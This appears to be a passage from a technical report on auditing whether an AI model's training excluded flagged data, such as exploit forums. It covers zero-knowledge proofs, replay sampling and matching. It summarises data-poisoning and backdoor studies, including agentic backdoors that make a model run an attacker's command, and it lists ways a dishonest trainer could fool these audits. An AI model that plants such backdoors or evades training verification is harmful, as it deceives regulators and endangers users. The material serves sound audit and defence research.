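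All of these lookups let anyone with a copy of a page find out whether the trainer used it. The trainer can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each hash. But then an outsider can't tell from a page where in the list to look for its hash, so the trainer has to search the data and prove that it searched honestly.

### Searching a secret dataset

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system for this called ZkAudit. It combines a zero-knowledge proof of training with proofs about the training data:

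1. The trainer commits to each training example, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the training order.
3. The trainer starts from random weights or a public model, proves every training step, and publishes a commitment to the final weights.
4. An outsider sends a question in the form of a program. The trainer runs it on the committed data or weights and publishes the answer, with a proof that the answer is correct.

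The proof of training rules out undeclared batches, and the outsider's program can search the declared ones for flagged sources. The trainer can still refuse to answer a question, for instance if the answer would reveal the data.

One test was a copyright audit of 1,020 flower photographs. A program reduced each photograph to a list of numbers describing its features, and the trainer proved that none of these lists was similar to the list for a copyright holder's picture. The audit cost $108, about ten cents per image. At that price per item, searching a billion pages would cost $100 million. ZkAudit's proofs of training covered only small image classifiers and a film recommender, and such proofs remain far too expensive for the full training of a large language model.

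The copyright holder in this test has to reveal the picture, or at least its features. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis by Sharma (2026) at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), addresses a case in which the owner of the flagged data can't reveal it either. (This is not the Sharma who co-wrote *Training Witnesses*.) A bank suspects that a financial technology company trained a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records. If the bank hands the records to an auditor to prove its case, it may break European data protection law. The proposed protocol has three parties:

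1. Before training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records.
2. The trainer publishes a commitment to its own training data.
3. After training, the trainer proves that the committed data produced the weights.
4. The auditor takes the commitment to each training record and checks whether the bank's set contains it.

The auditor's check uses a zero-knowledge set, a construction by Micali, Rabin and Kilian. It works like a tree with a place for every possible record, so a proof can show that one place is filled or empty without revealing anything about the others. To support an exclusion claim, the proof would have to show that every training record's place is empty.

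In tests on a public dataset of credit-card customers, the protocol identified every record that came from the bank and matched none of the others. Each check added 20 kilobytes and took 4.5 milliseconds, regardless of the dataset's size. For a billion records, the checks would add 20 terabytes and take 52 days on a single processor. In the largest configuration, with batches of 256 records and 23 features per record, proving one training step took about three seconds and produced about 80 kilobytes of proof. The protocol handles only linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than neural networks.

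The protocol also has a security gap. The trainer commits to its data twice, by column for the proof of training and by row for the lookup, but the protocol does not ensure that the two commitments describe the same data. A dishonest trainer could include the stolen records in the column commitment and replace them with harmless ones in the row commitment. Sharma names closing this gap as the top priority for future work.

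### What counts as a match

A company can defeat an exact lookup by changing one character in a record. If the company adds a space to a forum post before training on it, the post's hash changes, and the company can truthfully prove that the original is not in its dataset. Rounding every income to the nearest ten would hide most of the bank's records in the same way.

Hashing short runs of tokens, as Liu and Sharma do, makes matching less fragile. They treat a run as the digits of a number. With runs of three and the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1, the first run gives 314. To get the next one, the program drops the 3, shifts the remaining digits and adds the new 1, which gives 141. This makes it quick to hash every run in a batch. (The real system uses a larger base and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.)

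If each run has 20 tokens, a post of 200 tokens contains 181 overlapping runs. Changing one token breaks at most 20 of them, so at least 161 can still match. But ten evenly spaced changes break every run. Shorter runs would be harder to break, but they would also match everyday phrases in unrelated pages. A full paraphrase would leave almost no matching runs of a useful length.

The flagged list names websites, but a hash of a page's text does not show which site the page came from. Without source labels, a trainer can only prove the absence of particular texts that the verifier already has, not of everything from a given forum, which may include deleted posts that nobody else kept.

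If each leaf includes the page's web address and the trainer sorts the leaves by address, one proof can cover an entire site. Suppose two neighbouring leaves are pages from examplebakery.com and eyecare.org. Every address beginning with exploitforum.com would fall between them, so the dataset has no page with such an address. However, the trainer supplies the addresses and could enter false ones, and forum posts copied to another site would have a different address anyway. To rely on the addresses, the verifier would need independent evidence of where each page came from.

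The verifier needs fuzzy matching to catch paraphrases. ZkAudit used it in its flower test. A program turns each item into a list of numbers, so that items with similar content get similar lists. The trainer then proves that no training item's list is too close to a flagged item's. No single order keeps all similar items together, so sorting can't reduce this to a check of two neighbours, and the trainer has to process every item in the dataset.

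The two sides also have to agree on how similar a page must be to a flagged post to count as a match. A strict limit would miss heavily reworded posts, while a loose one would flag legitimate security blogs that describe the same exploits. If the program wrongly flagged one page in 100,000, a dataset of a billion pages would produce 10,000 false matches, and someone would have to examine them without exposing the rest of the data. A trainer who knew the program in advance could also reword the posts until they passed, so the verifier should choose the program after the trainer has committed to the data.

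### How little data can do harm

Even a perfect search covers only the dataset the trainer committed to. If the verifier replays random parts of the training run to show that the trainer used nothing else, it has to replay enough to catch a harmful amount of undeclared data. Research on backdoors provides the clearest evidence of how small that amount can be.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, including the largest, which trained on 260 billion tokens. The other half were smaller models that trained on half or double that ratio. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger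 phrase appeared in its input. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then a few hundred random tokens.

They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the model's perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The number of documents mattered far more than their share of the data. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. The running example has ten million tokens of forum text, about 24 times as many.

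The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

Later work supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to give a four-billion-weight model a hidden habit of misusing its software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples.

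*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a harder goal still: making an agent download and run an attacker's program by poisoning only the pre-training data. Poisoning 2,500 documents produced the weak backdoor described earlier. Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents, worked far better when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. The model with four billion weights then issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion weights. Larger models may therefore be more vulnerable.

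None of these experiments measured how much forum text it would take to teach a model to write exploits. A general skill may well require more data than a fixed response to a trigger. A check that misses a few hundred documents might be acceptable to a regulator worried about such skills, but not to one worried about planted backdoors.

### What random replay would catch

Suppose the trainer hides 250 documents and the verifier replays each step with a probability of 1%. Assume for now that a replay always exposes a step that used even one hidden document. The sampling formula gives very different results depending on where the documents are:

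| Where the trainer hides the documents | False steps | Chance of detection | Share of steps to replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 250 steps | 250 | 92% | 1.2% |
| 25 in each of ten steps | 10 | 10% | 26% |
| All in one step | 1 | 1% | 95% |

Only the top row resembles the evenly spread tampering that Liu and Sharma tested.

Packing the documents into fewer batches may make them less effective. Souly and colleagues resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When poisoned text made up more of each batch, the model needed more poisoned text in total to learn the behaviour. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, however much each step contains.

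This offers only limited protection against a dishonest trainer. Four batches made up entirely of poisoned text were enough to install the German backdoor. Each contained 1,024 sequences, so the total was about 16 times the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. An outside attacker might struggle to get that much text into a training set, but a trainer can add as much as it likes. A verifier replaying 1% of steps would have a 3.9% chance of replaying at least one of the four poisoned batches.

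A developer could bring the chance of detection back to 1% by training off the record and swapping in the resulting weights at one step, unless the verifier notices the jump in the weights or has separate evidence of the unrecorded training.

### When a replay misses a hidden document

The table assumes that the verifier can recognise every false step, which is safe only if replay is exact or nearly exact. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so one of them would make up about 0.3% of a batch in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, and less in a run with bigger batches.

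Choi and colleagues measure reproduction error relative to how far the weights moved:

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints before and after the stretch, and Ŵᵢ is the result of the replay. Suppose the weights moved a distance of 1 in both versions and the hidden document made the results differ by 0.003, a relative error of 0.3%. If honest runs on different hardware can differ by 0.5%, the verifier has to accept the step.

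A document can change an update by more or less than its share of the batch, depending on the size and direction of its gradient. But Suliman and colleagues found that replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes caused no more error than rounding did, at least with the 16-bit format bfloat16. One document would be an even smaller share of the GPT-2 batch.

If a replay exposed a false step only one time in ten, the 92% chance of detection would fall to 22%. If the difference were always within the tolerance, the chance would be zero even if the verifier replayed every step. Exact replay removes this problem, so a verifier who wants to rule out small amounts of data needs both exact replay and a large sample.

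### Starting weights with an unknown history

A complete record of a training run covers only the data used in that run. If the run started from an existing model, the claim that flagged sources were left out also depends on the data used to train that model.

ZkAudit lets a trainer start from a public model, which stops the trainer from secretly preparing the weights. But some public models come from developers who never published their training data. If such a model had been trained on the exploit forums, the company could fine-tune it on clean pages, document that run fully, and still release a model that had learned from the forums. Liu and Sharma make no guarantee about the starting weights because they want their system to work for fine-tuning.

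Later training on clean data does not reliably remove the effects of earlier poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned models went through three further stages of training on clean data. The strongest backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models also did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning. Souly and colleagues had found that clean training gradually weakened their German backdoor, so persistence seems to depend on the behaviour and how the model learned it.

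As with replay and proofs of training, the remedy is to start from random weights that the trainer did not choose, or to have an equally complete record for every earlier model.

### Training on another model's output

Companies often train a model on text that another model, the teacher, has written. If the teacher trained on the exploit forums, it could write programming exercises that teach the same exploits in new words. The company could then commit to the exercises, train on them as declared, and prove that its dataset contains no forum post. A search for exact wording would find nothing, and fuzzy matching would work only if the exercises stayed close to the original posts.

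A teacher model may also pass on traits through text that has no visible connection to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes expressed a preference for cats too. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a Gemma model with four billion weights.

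*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) extends the result, reporting that students often became more likely to show the teacher's trait or a related one, and that the transfers between traits formed clear clusters. If so, a verifier who tested the student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss part of what it picked up.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to fine-tuning with LoRA's add-on matrices. If that is right, the effect may matter less when a trainer updates all of a model's weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 harder to interpret.

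The cat experiment also concerned a preference, so it does not show that a model could learn to write exploits from lists of numbers. The more immediate concern is a teacher model that explains the exploits openly in its own words. Still, because of subliminal learning, reading synthetic data carefully may not reveal everything a student model will learn from it.

The verifier therefore has to know which models generated the synthetic data and what those models trained on. The two sides also need to agree beforehand on what the exclusion claim covers. If a company's teacher model trained on the forums but the company's own model did not, the company could truthfully say "We did not train on the forums" but not "nothing in our training data derives from the forums." To prove the stronger claim, the company would need a training record for each teacher, and for any model that generated data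 for that teacher.

### Harm from sources nobody flagged

Showing that a trainer left out every flagged source does not show that the remaining data is harmless. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies attackers who post comments on ordinary web pages. It estimates that such comments could reach 0.13% of the documents in the Common Crawl archive, whereas Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent version of the Allen Institute's corpus. At the 0.13% rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, which is feasible with automated software. The comments did not seem to make quality filters more likely to reject a page.

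Poisoned text doesn't have to look suspicious. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the most effective documents stated the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent were less effective and would have been easier to filter out.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data. The company could prove that it used nothing from the 200 flagged websites, but its model could still have learned a backdoor from comments on a recipe site.
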